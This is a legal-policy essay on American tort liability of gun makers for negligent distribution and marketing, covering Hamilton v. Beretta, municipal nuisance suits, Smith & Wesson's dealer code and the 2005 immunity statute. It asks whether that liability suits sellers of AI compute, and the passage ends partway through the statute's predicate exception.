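# Gun makers' liability for distribution and marketing as a model for sellers of AI compute

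## When a supplier answers for what others do with its product

Negligent distribution is a theory of liability in American tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury. The plaintiff accepts that the product was lawful and worked as designed, but argues that the company took too little care over its sales channels, so the product reached people likely to misuse it. Shooting victims and cities began bringing such suits against gun makers in the 1990s. Congress stopped most of them in 2005 with an immunity statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). Some states have since passed laws that allow some of these suits again, and Ukrainian civilians have sued the chipmakers Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel on a similar theory.

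### Sale, defect and distribution

Suppose a man buys a pistol in a shop and shoots a stranger with it. To sue the company that made the pistol, the stranger has to decide what the company did wrong.

A plaintiff might argue that selling pistols to the public is wrongful in itself, because some buyers are bound to shoot people. If a court accepted this, a maker could avoid liability only by leaving the market. American courts have mostly rejected the argument. They do impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was, for a few abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that courts hesitate to add to the list and typically decline to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left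 the maker's hands. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports restraint with the example of an AI model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Hardly any court would make the developer pay merely for releasing the model, and a rule that did so would discourage products whose benefits go largely to people other than the seller. This argument is strongest for general-purpose goods, and it is less clear how far it applies to pistols.

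The stranger might instead say that the pistol was defective, for example because it went off when dropped. The wrong then lies in the pistol itself, and the criminal's role may matter less. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, include a 2013 example, *Collins v. Navistar*. Someone had thrown concrete at a truck, causing a death, and the plaintiffs blamed the angle and composition of the windshield. The trial judge told the jury that the maker could avoid liability by showing that it could not have foreseen anyone exploiting a situation it had created to commit such a crime. The appeals court said this was the wrong test, because the thrower had not chosen the truck for its windshield. Most victims of gun crime cannot claim a defect, because the gun worked as intended.

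The remaining kind of complaint is about distribution or marketing. The plaintiff accepts that the pistol was lawful and sound, but alleges that the maker kept supplying a shop with a long record of selling to traffickers, or advertised in a way that courted dangerous buyers. A maker that loses such a case can keep selling pistols if it changes how it sells them. Defendants tend to reply that this is the complaint about sale in disguise, and some legal authority supports them. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the Institute described the retail sale of cars and firearms as traditionally acceptable. It thought it "troublesome" simply to send juries claims that a shop had failed to screen its customers, but it asked only that judges consider the policy first. Courts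 have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not find out whether their customers hold valid licenses. But the passage concerns a shop selling to strangers, and a manufacturer with a file of reports about one particular shop is in a different position.

### Duty, breach and cause

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. An everyday accident can illustrate all five. A bakery's driver parks a van on a hill and carries the bread indoors without setting the parking brake. The van rolls away and breaks a cyclist's leg.

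Duty concerns whether the driver owed the cyclist any care, and he did. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a default duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and owes it to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. The judge decides whether a duty exists, so a defendant who wins on duty never faces a jury.

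Breach means falling short of that care. Leaving the brake off on a hill is a plain case.

Factual cause requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach. For example, a driver forgets to set the handbrake, and his van rolls into a cyclist. If the brake cable had already snapped, the van would have rolled even with the handbrake set, so the cyclist's claim against the driver for forgetting it fails.

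Proximate cause requires the harm to be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. The usual standard is foreseeability, according to *Negligence Torts*, a university textbook from VCU Pressbooks. If an unbraked van hits a cyclist, a broken leg is the kind of harm that makes such a van dangerous. But if the cyclist's sister hears the news, forgets a pan on the stove and burns down her kitchen, the driver will almost certainly not have to pay for the kitchen, even though the fire would not have happened without his lapse.

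Judges have a piece of algebra for breach. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an opinion that Judge Learned Hand wrote for the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 men from a tug readjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way, the barges drifted down on a tanker, and the tanker's propeller holed one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat. Nobody knew she was leaking, because her attendant had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. Did her owner have to keep someone aboard? Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution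 if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the loss it guards against, discounted by the chance of that loss. Hand put no figures in. The Second Circuit held only that in a crowded wartime harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges about, the owner should have had a man aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had some excuse, and it left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

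To use invented figures, if an unbraked van rolls away once in 10,000 stops and does $200,000 of harm each time, P × L is $20 a stop. Pulling the brake lever takes almost no effort, so the driver must do it. The formula would not require paying a second employee $30 a stop to sit in the cab.

The precaution at issue in *Carroll Towing* was one against other people's mistakes. The tug's men had handled the lines badly, and Hand thought it foreseeable that somebody would in the "haste and bustle" of the harbor. So a supplier still has to weigh a risk when someone else is at fault. P has to be the part of the probability that the precaution would remove. A gun maker that cuts off one crooked dealer does little for safety if the traffickers simply move to the next, but it may do a good deal if they have nowhere as convenient to go. Usually nobody has these numbers. The formula is a way of arranging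 an argument about reasonable care, and it doesn't apply where a judge has already found that the defendant owed no duty.

### When a crime comes in between

Suppose instead that the driver sets the brake but leaves the engine running and the doors open, and a thief jumps in, speeds off and hits the cyclist. The cyclist would be unhurt if the driver had not been careless. But under the older common-law rule, the cyclist's claim against the driver failed because the thief's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility.

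*Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* (Robertson, 1992) describes two defenses that are common in such cases and usually work together. One is that the crime was a superseding cause of the harm. The other is that nobody has a general duty to act to protect another person from harm. Robertson remarks that first-year law students begin with much the same instinct, which is to pursue the mugger and leave the careless bystander alone. Victims sue the bystander anyway because muggers seldom have money or insurance.

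The no-duty defense rests on the difference between misfeasance, which is acting wrongly, and nonfeasance, which is failing to act. Selling a gun is an act, but plaintiffs in distribution cases very often complain of an omission, such as the maker's failure to monitor its dealers or restrict bulk sales. Many of these suits depend on whether that omission counts as careless selling or as a failure to police independent dealers.

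The rule about superseding crimes has softened. A California court wrote in 1979 that the rule had lost "its universal application and its dogmatic rigidity". Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, the defendant must now prove that it neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone was likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act. The reasoning is hard to fault. If conduct is careless because it might lead to a crime, that crime can hardly excuse it. For example, leaving a van open with its engine running is careless mainly because somebody might steal it.

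Other states have changed the rule less, or in a different way. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019), in a case about teenagers and a stolen taxi, kept the superseding-cause defense for unforeseeable crimes, including criminally reckless acts, although it had earlier abolished the defense where the later act was merely negligent. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), in a suit against a taxi company, recounted a lower court's reasoning that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm fell within the scope of the risks to be expected. The old rule also survives in part in California, where an appeals court wrote in 1993 that criminal conduct will "ordinarily" supersede earlier negligence.

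A gun plaintiff can win the argument about the broken chain of causation and still lose on duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability for it would be unfair. They add that courts have openly shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they feared the social consequences of allowing such suits and partly because the suits would be hard to administer.

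### Other ways to plead the case

Because negligence has these gaps, plaintiffs usually plead other theories beside it.

Negligent entrustment is supplying a dangerous thing to a particular person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. A common example is lending a car to a reckless driver. A dealer who sells a pistol to a customer making threats clearly meets this definition, but a manufacturer who knows only that some buyers are dangerous does not.

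A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as safety in the streets. Governments bring most of these claims, and they can ask a court to order the defendant to fix the problem as well as to pay. A city that sues gun makers for public nuisance hopes to prove a general threat to safety without having to trace each gun to a shooting.

Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can use the defendant's violation of a statute to prove breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. The plaintiff must still prove causation.

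Aiding and abetting means deliberately helping another person commit a wrong, intending it to succeed. Carelessness is not enough, and under the Supreme Court's test, a merchant who only knows that some customers will misuse the goods is ordinarily not liable. But Mentzer (2025) finds that the common-law cases on the subject "have rarely been lucid".

### The gun chain and the compute chain

All these theories depend on what a company knows and whom it deals with, and therefore on its place in the supply chain. Guns usually pass through several businesses before reaching a customer. The makers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) sell to wholesale distributors, who sell to retail dealers, who sell to customers. These makers are upstream suppliers, meaning that they sell to intermediaries rather than to the final user. Only the dealer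 sees the buyer, and that person may be making a straw purchase, which means buying a gun for someone else while claiming to be the real buyer. Straw purchases are a common form of diversion, the movement of a product from lawful trade to a buyer who is not legally allowed to have it. The gun's path is easier to see after police recover it, when the federal firearms bureau can contact each licensed business in turn to follow the gun from maker to wholesaler to dealer to purchaser (ATF 2025).

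AI compute comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. "Compute seller" here means any company that sells accelerators or servers containing them, or rents them out as a cloud service.

| Gun chain | Meets the final user? | Compute chain | Meets the final user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Usually not | Chip designer | Sometimes; some AI developers buy directly |
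| Distributor | No | Server maker or reseller | Sometimes; some developers buy their own servers |
| Dealer | Yes, unless the buyer is a straw purchaser | Cloud provider | Yes, unless the customer is a front or resells the service |
| Buyer | Is the final user, at least at first | AI developer | Is the final user of the chips |

The rows match only roughly. *Segment Information*, in the annual report that NVIDIA, the largest accelerator designer, filed in February 2026, lists distributors and server makers among the direct customers, but also cloud providers and AI model makers. Cloud providers and model makers are also among the indirect customers, who buy through another company. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of the year's $216 billion in revenue, whereas a gun maker's products end up in thousands of shops. A company with so few large customers ought to know each of them well,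 but a large customer may be a server builder, in which case the customers that matter are the builder's own. NVIDIA did estimate that 76% of its data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. So it had some idea of which regions its end customers were in, but that is much less than knowing their names.

Renting out AI compute has no real counterpart in the gun trade. In August 2026 NVIDIA listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius as partners running racks of its newest system. Companies like these keep the machines and sell time on them, so they can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous, while a gun dealer cannot take back a pistol it has sold. Diverted chips are mostly smuggled past export controls, and their sellers have about as little control over them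 as a gun seller has over a trafficked gun.

The compute chain also has a further link, because the person who does harm may be a customer of the AI developer. The developer is the final user of the chips, while the customer uses a finished model and has never dealt with a compute seller. Van der Merwe and colleagues list cloud providers and chip manufacturers among the businesses that tort law might usefully govern, but leave them to future work.

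Would liability for negligent distribution and marketing, rather than for merely selling a product, suit companies that sell AI accelerators or rent out access to them? If so, how much care should such a company have to take over buyers it may never meet?

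## Hamilton v. Beretta and the negligent distribution suits before 2005

Before the mid-1990s, people who sued gun makers over shootings usually argued that the maker was liable for selling the gun at all, and they usually lost. Halbrook (2004), a lawyer who writes in defense of gun rights, lists several courts that found no duty. In one of their cases, *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1989), a policeman wounded in the attempt on President Reagan's life sued the revolver's maker. Maryland's highest court did allow a claim over cheap "Saturday Night Special" handguns in 1985, but a state statute later superseded the ruling.

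Courts applying New York law were no more receptive after a gunman attacked passengers on a Long Island Rail Road train in 1993. Survivors and relatives sued the makers of his pistol and hollow-point bullets for choosing to sell such products to civilians, and both suits failed. In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, Weinstein (1999), the federal trial judge in Brooklyn, treated those suits as challenges to the sale itself, though they were framed differently. The complaint in *Hamilton* was narrower. It alleged that the makers could lawfully sell handguns but sold them carelessly.

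### The trial in Brooklyn

Freddie Hamilton's seventeen-year-old son, Njuzi Ray, was shot dead in Brooklyn in July 1993. When her suit went to trial in January 1999, it covered seven shootings in and around New York City. The defendants were twenty-five handgun makers that together supplied most of the American market. The plaintiffs argued that these companies marketed their guns indiscriminately and did little to control which shops sold them, so traffickers could buy new handguns in states with lax laws, often through straw purchasers, and resell them on the street in New York.

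Much of the evidence concerned where the guns came from. Joseph Vince, who had run the crime gun analysis branch of the federal firearms bureau (ATF), testified that traffickers bought in the southeast because guns there were abundant, cheap and easy to get. Howard Andrews, a biostatistician at Columbia University, analyzed ATF's records of traced guns and concluded that about 43% of New York's crime guns between 1993 and 1996 came from the southeast, and 85 to 90% from outside the state. Vince added that most crime guns came out of retail shops rather than being stolen. This was good evidence of large-scale diversion, but it did not show that any particular maker had been careless.

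The plaintiffs relied partly on testimony from people in the industry. Robert Hass, an executive at Smith & Wesson for eleven years, testified that makers could rewrite their contracts to cut off retailers who sold many guns to one person in a short time, or whose guns kept turning up in crimes. He said makers already cut off retailers who advertised below the agreed price, "and God knows we did that enough". David Stewart, a marketing professor, pointed to the makers of spray paint and fertilizer, who restrict how shops sell their products. The plaintiffs' witnesses recommended selling only through dealers with a real shop and stock, keeping new guns out of gun shows, and using ATF's trace requests to find the shops that supplied a disproportionate number of crime guns.

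At least one company, Sturm Ruger, already did some of this. Since 1985 it had required its distributors to sell only to dealers who kept guns in stock, and the jury cleared it. The jurors asked for the distribution agreements during deliberations, and they cleared the makers whose contracts barred sales to dealers without a walk-in place of business. So the jurors seem to have had a workable idea of what reasonable care required.

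The jury found fifteen of the twenty-five makers negligent. It found that the negligence of nine of the fifteen was a proximate cause of at least one of the shootings of Leroy Sabb, Kei Sunada and Stephen Fox.

| Maker | Share of market | Shootings it helped cause | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Arms | 0.23% | Sabb, Sunada, Fox | $9,200 |
| Arcadia | 0.85% | Sabb, Sunada | None |
| Beretta | 6.03% | Sabb, Fox | $241,200 |
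| Bryco | 5.29% | Sabb | None |
| Colt | 4.14% | Sabb, Sunada | None |
| Glock | 4.29% | Sabb | None |
| Phoenix | 1.3% | Sabb | None |
| Sigarms | 0% | Sabb | None |
| Taurus | 6.8% | Sabb, Sunada, Fox | $272,000 |

The jury also found Calico, Freedom Arms, Interarms, Jennings, K.B.I. and Sundance negligent, but found that they had caused none of the seven shootings. It found the other ten makers, including Smith & Wesson, not negligent. The jury awarded nothing for the deaths of Sabb and Sunada. Weinstein suggested that the jurors might have thought both men died too quickly to suffer.

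Only Stephen Fox and his mother won money. Fox was sixteen when a friend, Alfred Adkins, shot him in Queens in November 1994 and left a bullet lodged in his brain. Adkins had apparently bought the pistol out of a car trunk from a seller who said it came from "the south". The police never found the gun, but a spent cartridge showed it was a .25 caliber.

### Paying by market share

Because the pistol was missing, Fox could not show who had made it. Weinstein let him use market-share liability, under which each maker pays in proportion to its share of the market for the product that did the harm. New York's highest court had adopted this rule in 1989 for DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters many years later. By then, few of the daughters could identify the maker of the pills their mothers had taken.

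If D is the victim's total loss and s is a maker's share of the market, the maker owes

s × D

The jury put the Foxes' losses at $4 million. The three makers it found liable had a combined share of 13.06%, so they owed $522,400 in total, and the Foxes could not collect the rest.

Unlike a pill, a gun often leaves behind a bullet or cartridge that narrows down the possible makers. Weinstein therefore told the jurors that if they could identify the maker, it should bear the whole loss. If they could identify only the type of gun, such as a .25 caliber, they should base each maker's liability on its share of the market for that type. If they could identify neither, they should use its share of the market for all handguns.

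Oddly, the method left Taurus owing the most in Fox's case, although it was not among the five companies that the defense's ballistics expert said could have made the pistol. The plaintiffs' expert had reached no conclusion. *Lucky Shot* (1999), a critical report in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described six days of deliberation in which the jurors repeatedly announced that they were deadlocked, and suggested that their verdict was a compromise. Weinstein thought they had acted "with great discrimination". Their findings on negligence fit the evidence about contracts, but it is harder to explain why they found that Beretta had helped cause two of the shootings and not the third.

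### Why New York's highest court found no duty

The makers appealed to the Second Circuit, a federal court. Because the case depended on state law, the Second Circuit asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the makers owed the victims a duty of reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns, and whether a court could divide liability by market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, on April 26, 2001, the Court of Appeals answered no to both questions. Weinstein (2003) quoted the main passages in *National Ass'n for the Advancement of Colored People v. Acusport, Inc*.

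The court began with the rule that people generally have no duty to control the conduct of others. New York makes exceptions where the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim gives it the means to reduce the danger, as a parent can restrain a child or a tavern owner can protect a customer. The plaintiffs argued that makers had such a relationship with their distributors and dealers. But at least a wholesaler and a shop stood between the maker and the shooter, and often several later owners or a thief did too. The court required a "tangible showing" that the makers were a direct link in the causal chain to these injuries and were "realistically in a position to prevent the wrongs".

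The court held that the foreseeability of gun crime did not by itself create a duty. Anyone can foresee gun crime, so a duty based on foreseeability alone would be owed to every shooting victim, which the court called a "specter of limitless liability". A plaintiff in negligence has to show a duty owed to him or her in particular and not just to society. The court also found nothing in the record to show how much careless marketing had added to the risk. Criminals would have found some guns even if every maker had been careful, so the plaintiffs needed evidence of the added risk.

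The refusal was limited. The court thought that negligent entrustment "might well support" a duty to stop selling to a distributor if the maker knew, or had reason to know, that the distributor was consistently making substantial sales to traffickers. Proof that specific groups of dealers played a disproportionate part in supplying the illegal market could also help establish a duty. The Hamilton plaintiffs had shown that makers knew about trafficking in general, but not that any maker knew about a particular bad dealer or that one of the seven guns had come from such a dealer.

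The court refused market-share liability partly because guns are not interchangeable, as DES pills were. It also held that market share did not "accurately measure defendants' conduct". Suppose two makers each have 5% of the market, and one sells half its guns through dubious dealers while the other sells a twentieth of them that way. Under market-share liability, both would pay the same damages. At trial Weinstein had replied that the jury had already cleared the makers who restricted their sales, so any remaining differences were accidental. This seems hasty, because the remaining makers could still differ in how careless they were, and nobody had measured that. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001), a notice from a group that had filed a brief supporting the makers, welcomed the ruling as a defense of basic tort principles.

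In August 2001 the Second Circuit applied the state court's answer in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (Cardamone, 2001), and the Foxes lost their award.

A later case, *Williams v. Beemiller*, suggests that better evidence could help plaintiffs. The plaintiffs there could name the maker, distributor and dealer who had handled the gun. A state appeals court let their negligence claim go forward, contrasting it with *Hamilton*, where the plaintiffs could draw no connection between specific makers and the criminals. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2013), the court repeated that a duty may arise from a relationship between the defendant and the third person who does the harm.

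### The cities and the NAACP

Around thirty cities and counties also sued the gun industry, beginning with New Orleans and Chicago in late 1998. Many pleaded public nuisance. The injury they alleged was the whole supply of illegal guns in their streets, so they did not have to prove a duty to any one victim.

Cincinnati had the most success on the legal questions. It sued in April 1999, and two lower courts dismissed its case. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three. The majority accepted that the makers did not control the guns when the shootings happened, but thought it enough that they allegedly controlled the creation and supply of the illegal market. The court ruled only on the complaint, and Cincinnati dropped the suit in 2003, before the allegations were tested at trial.

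Undercover police officers in Chicago had bought guns in suburban shops while making it fairly plain that they should not have them. The city used this evidence in a suit that sought $433 million to cover its costs. An appeals court allowed the suit in 2002, but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected it two years later. The judges doubted that the public has a right to be free from the threat that other people will misuse a lawful product. They found that the makers and distributors owed the city no duty, and that even the dealers were too remote from the harm, which came from many separate crimes by people they did not control. The judges thought any change should be left to the legislature.

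Courts also rejected other cities' suits because the harm was too remote from the gun makers' conduct. In *People v. Sturm, Ruger* (2003), a New York appeals court cited several failed suits, including one from Bridgeport, Connecticut, and one from Florida. Connecticut's supreme court had thought Bridgeport's losses too indirect, while in Florida a statute reserved gun regulation to the state. The New York court then dismissed the state attorney general's nuisance suit. According to Casemine's copy of the ruling, the court relied on *Hamilton* and thought the legislature and executive were better placed to deal with the problem.

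That decision came in June 2003, while Weinstein was considering a nuisance suit by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The NAACP sought only an order making the industry change how it sold guns, not damages. It had a great advantage over the Hamilton plaintiffs because ATF had released far more of its trace data to the parties.

The trial took six weeks, and the jury's verdict was only advisory. Reason's *Shot Down* reports that the jurors rejected the claims against 45 companies and could not agree about 23 others. Weinstein made his own findings. He concluded that makers and distributors had contributed to a public nuisance, and that they could keep thousands of guns from criminals by monitoring their sales and writing good practices into their contracts. When Virginia, a major source of New York's illegal handguns, limited how many one person could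 buy, the limit cut off most of that supply almost at once. Weinstein thought that makers could impose the same limit by contract.

Weinstein also relied on an estimate by the plaintiff's expert Lucy Allen. Many gun dealers closed after the rules for them tightened in 1993 and 1994. For each state, Allen compared the number of dealers that closed with the fall in handgun homicides in the states its guns flowed to. She estimated that there would have been about 1,500 more homicides in 2000 if those dealers had stayed open. Homicide was falling across the country in those years for many reasons, so her estimate deserves some caution. Weinstein thought the industry could understandably contend that its contribution to gun crime was "relatively slight", but he found that contribution appreciable and largely avoidable.

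The NAACP still lost. In New York a private plaintiff in public nuisance must show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and the NAACP had shown only that its members suffered more of the same injury. Sebok (2003), in *A Recent Ruling By Judge Weinstein Suggests that In the Future, Lawsuits*, took the decision to mean that the NAACP was the wrong plaintiff. A state or city apparently did not have to show a special injury. But New York's attorney general had just lost a case that ended before the court considered the kind of evidence the NAACP had.

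### Gary's twenty-seven years

Gary, Indiana, sued gun makers and local dealers at the end of August 1999. The Conversation's *Gary, Indiana’s lawsuit against gunmakers is shot down by a new law* lists eleven leading makers among the defendants and describes the city's claim that a small group of shops made a large share of the state's illegal sales. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2001, and the Indiana Supreme Court revived it in 2003. ProPublica later called it the last remaining suit of its generation.

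In 2024 the Indiana legislature passed a law under which only the state attorney general may bring suits like Gary's against gun manufacturers. The law reached back to August 27, 1999, within days of Gary's filing, and its backers openly said that they were targeting the city's suit. A county judge refused to apply the law retroactively, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed that decision in December 2025. As The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Supreme Court declines to reopen Gary lawsuit against gun manufacturers* explains, the appeals judges held that Gary had no vested right that the law could violate, though they conceded that this might look unfair.

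In May 2026 the Indiana Supreme Court voted four to one not to hear the city's appeal, and gave no reasons. The lawsuit had lasted twenty-seven years without reaching a jury. Indiana Public Media's *Gary’s 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision* (2026) quotes Brady, the gun control group that represented the city, as accepting that the case was over.

### Unlimited victims and chosen distributors

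Chris Jeter, who sponsored the Indiana law, told reporters that if a city could sue an entire industry whenever someone misused a lawful product, there would be "no limiting principle left". The New York Court of Appeals had much the same worry in 2001, because a gun maker does not control traffickers or robbers, and they could shoot anyone.

The plaintiffs replied that a maker chooses its distributors, can decide by contract which shops they may supply, and can stop selling to distributors that break the contract. Hass's testimony makes this argument hard to dismiss. A company that can find out which retailers are cutting prices, and punish them for it, has power over how shops sell its guns. Sturm Ruger had used such power for years. Weinstein therefore defined the duty in *Hamilton* as a duty to take reasonable steps at the point of sale to the primary distributors, and did not require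 makers to supervise criminals.

But control over shops is of little use to a maker that doesn't know which ones are dangerous, and on this point the makers had a better case. They received trace requests one gun at a time, and a shop with many traces may just sell many guns. They also warned that some of the proposed steps could interfere with law enforcement. In 2003 Weinstein was convinced that the traces, together with what the companies already knew, could identify the dangerous shops. A month earlier, the state appeals court had decided that the trace requests available to makers did not give them enough information. That court had only a complaint to consider, while Weinstein had heard six weeks of evidence at a trial where the experts disagreed on this point.

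The number of possible claimants is a separate difficulty. Weinstein answered that a careful maker would owe nothing, however many people were shot. That is true, but a maker could misjudge what a jury will consider careful. The United States had just under 300,000 firearm homicides between 1979 and 1998, or about 15,000 a year. If courts awarded a hypothetical $1 million for each death and divided liability by market share, a careless maker with 6.8% of the market would owe about $1 billion a year. The real figure would be lower, because many of those killings involved rifles or identifiable guns, but a judge could still reasonably hesitate to allow liability on that scale.

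That calculation depends largely on market-share liability. Suppose instead that a maker is liable only for guns it supplied to a particular shop after it had reason to know that the shop was selling to traffickers. The possible claimants are then the people shot with those guns, and the maker can limit their number by cutting off the shop. The objection about unlimited liability is therefore much weaker against this narrower claim than against the one the Hamilton plaintiffs tried, where it is strong. But most victims could not prove the narrower claim. The police recovered the gun in only one of the seven Hamilton shootings.

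### Smith & Wesson's code for dealers

In March 2000 one maker, Smith & Wesson, which the jury in Brooklyn had cleared a year earlier, agreed to supervise its dealers. The agreement was with the federal government and some states and cities, which promised in return to drop their suits against the company or not to bring any. Smith & Wesson also agreed to supply external locks within 60 days, build locks into its handguns within two years, and spend 2% of its revenue on developing guns that only an authorized user could fire.

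The rest was close to what the plaintiffs' witnesses had recommended. Smith & Wesson would supply only distributors and dealers who accepted a code of conduct. Dealers could not hand over a gun until the buyer's background check was complete, even where federal law allowed the sale after three days. A customer buying several handguns could take one home at once and had to wait fourteen days for the others. Dealers could sell at a gun show only if every seller there ran background checks. They also had to secure their stock, carry insurance and train their staff to recognize straw purchasers. If a disproportionate number of crime guns came from one dealer, the company might have to stop supplying it.

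Gun owners responded by boycotting Smith & Wesson, with the National Rifle Association's encouragement, and its sales fell sharply. No other major maker signed the agreement. Tomkins, Smith & Wesson's British parent, had bought the company for about $112 million in 1987 and sold it for $15 million in 2001. The George W. Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and it lapsed in practice.

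Weinstein had this kind of pressure in mind when he found in 2003 that some makers had tried to control irresponsible sales and had largely given up. He thought makers also held back for fear that a joint effort to reform would look like an admission of past wrongdoing. The boycott shows that a precaution can be easy to write into a contract but very expensive for the first company to adopt it. A legal duty on all makers would have removed much of that disadvantage, because customers could not have switched to a laxer one.

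### The Washington sniper settlement

The facts most favorable to the narrower claim involved Bull's Eye Shooter Supply, a gun shop in Tacoma, Washington. In October 2002 John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo killed ten people and wounded three in and around Washington, D.C. Neither could lawfully have a gun. Their rifle, made by Bushmaster, had come from Bull's Eye, which had no record of selling it and could not account for more than 200 other guns. Malvo said he had stolen the rifle from the shop.

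Two survivors and the families of several of the dead sued both companies. They accused the shop of losing track of its stock and Bushmaster of continuing to supply a dealer with such a record. The police had the rifle and knew its maker and its shop, so the plaintiffs avoided the problem that had defeated the Hamilton plaintiffs. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claims. In September 2004 the defendants settled for about $2.5 million. Bull's Eye paid $2 million and Bushmaster most of the rest. Bushmaster also agreed to teach its dealers safer sales practices, but did not admit liability. Because of the settlement, no court decided how much a maker must find out about a shop before shipping it more rifles. The following year Congress barred most suits of this kind.

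## The 2005 immunity statute and the dealer it did not protect

PLCAA passed the Senate 65 to 31 and the House 283 to 144, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 2005. In its findings, Congress declared that companies selling guns lawfully "are not, and should not, be liable" for the harm done by criminals who misuse them, and it called liability for a whole industry an abuse of the legal system. It also feared that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might extend the law further than any legislature had intended. Congress seems to have had in mind outcomes like the recent jury verdict and judicial findings from Weinstein's courtroom in Brooklyn.

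### What the act bars

The statute's main rule bars anyone from bringing a "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court. The statute also required courts to dismiss any such action that was already pending.

The act's protection therefore depends almost entirely on the definition of that phrase. The defendant must be a trade association or a manufacturer or seller of a "qualified product", which means a gun, ammunition or a component part of either that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce. The claim must also result from somebody's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. The definition covers suits by individuals and by cities, whether they seek money or a court order. A computer chip is not a qualified product, so the act does not protect a compute seller sued over a customer's crimes, and the seller has to rely on the ordinary rules of negligence.

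The statute's definition bars more suits than its findings might suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), Congress said it wanted to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals. But the definition omits the word "solely" and covers any claim "resulting from" criminal misuse. A company can therefore have immunity even if its own carelessness contributed to the harm, unless the plaintiff's claim fits one of six exceptions.

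| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| The seller has a conviction for supplying a gun for a violent or drug crime | A dealer goes to prison for selling a pistol to a man he knew would use it in a robbery, and the robbery victim sues the dealer |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se by a seller | A shop sells a pistol to a mentally ill woman after her mother has asked it not to, and she kills her father |
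| A knowing violation of a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns that proximately caused the harm | A dealer helps a straw purchaser falsify the federal sales form |
| Breach of contract or warranty | A maker guarantees that a pistol will not jam, it jams during a burglary, and the owner sues on the guarantee |
| A defect in design or manufacture | A pistol goes off when its owner drops it |
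| Enforcement by the U.S. Attorney General | The Attorney General takes a dealer to court for breaking federal gun laws |

The example of negligent entrustment comes from a real Missouri case, in which the shop's owner testified that he had told his staff to sell to anyone who passed the federal background check. In 2016 the Missouri Supreme Court held that PLCAA did not block the mother's negligent entrustment claim, and the shop settled for $2.2 million.

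However, an exception to the statute's immunity leaves state law unchanged and creates no new right to sue. After a gunman killed worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, families sued the store that had sold him his rifle. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that a sale cannot be negligent entrustment under Texas law, so the exception for negligent entrustment did not help the families.

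The exception for defects is also limited. If somebody commits a crime by deliberately firing a gun, the statute treats the crime as the sole proximate cause of the injury, even if the gun was defective. A Pennsylvania boy killed his friend with a pistol that he thought could not fire because the magazine was out. The friend's parents argued that the maker should have fitted a device, common on other pistols, that prevents firing without a magazine. An appeals panel sided with them in 2020 and held the entire statute unconstitutional, but the state's supreme court upheld it in 2025 and ruled that it barred the suit.

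The act leaves few ways to sue a manufacturer over an ordinary shooting. The maker will seldom have a criminal conviction, and the gun usually worked properly. The exception for negligent entrustment covers "sellers", which the act defines as importers, dealers and ammunition businesses. That includes wholesalers but not manufacturers as such, and a manufacturer would rarely know anything about the individual buyer anyway. The exception for knowing violations of a statute, however, expressly includes manufacturers, and it applies even when a criminal fired the gun.

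### What makes a statute "applicable" to gun sales?

Lawyers call this third exception the predicate exception because the plaintiff has to show that the company broke another law, the predicate. The act gives two examples. In the first, a company falsifies or omits a record that the law requires, or helps someone lie about a fact that affects whether a sale is legal. In the second, it helps sell a gun when it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that federal law forbids the buyer to have one.

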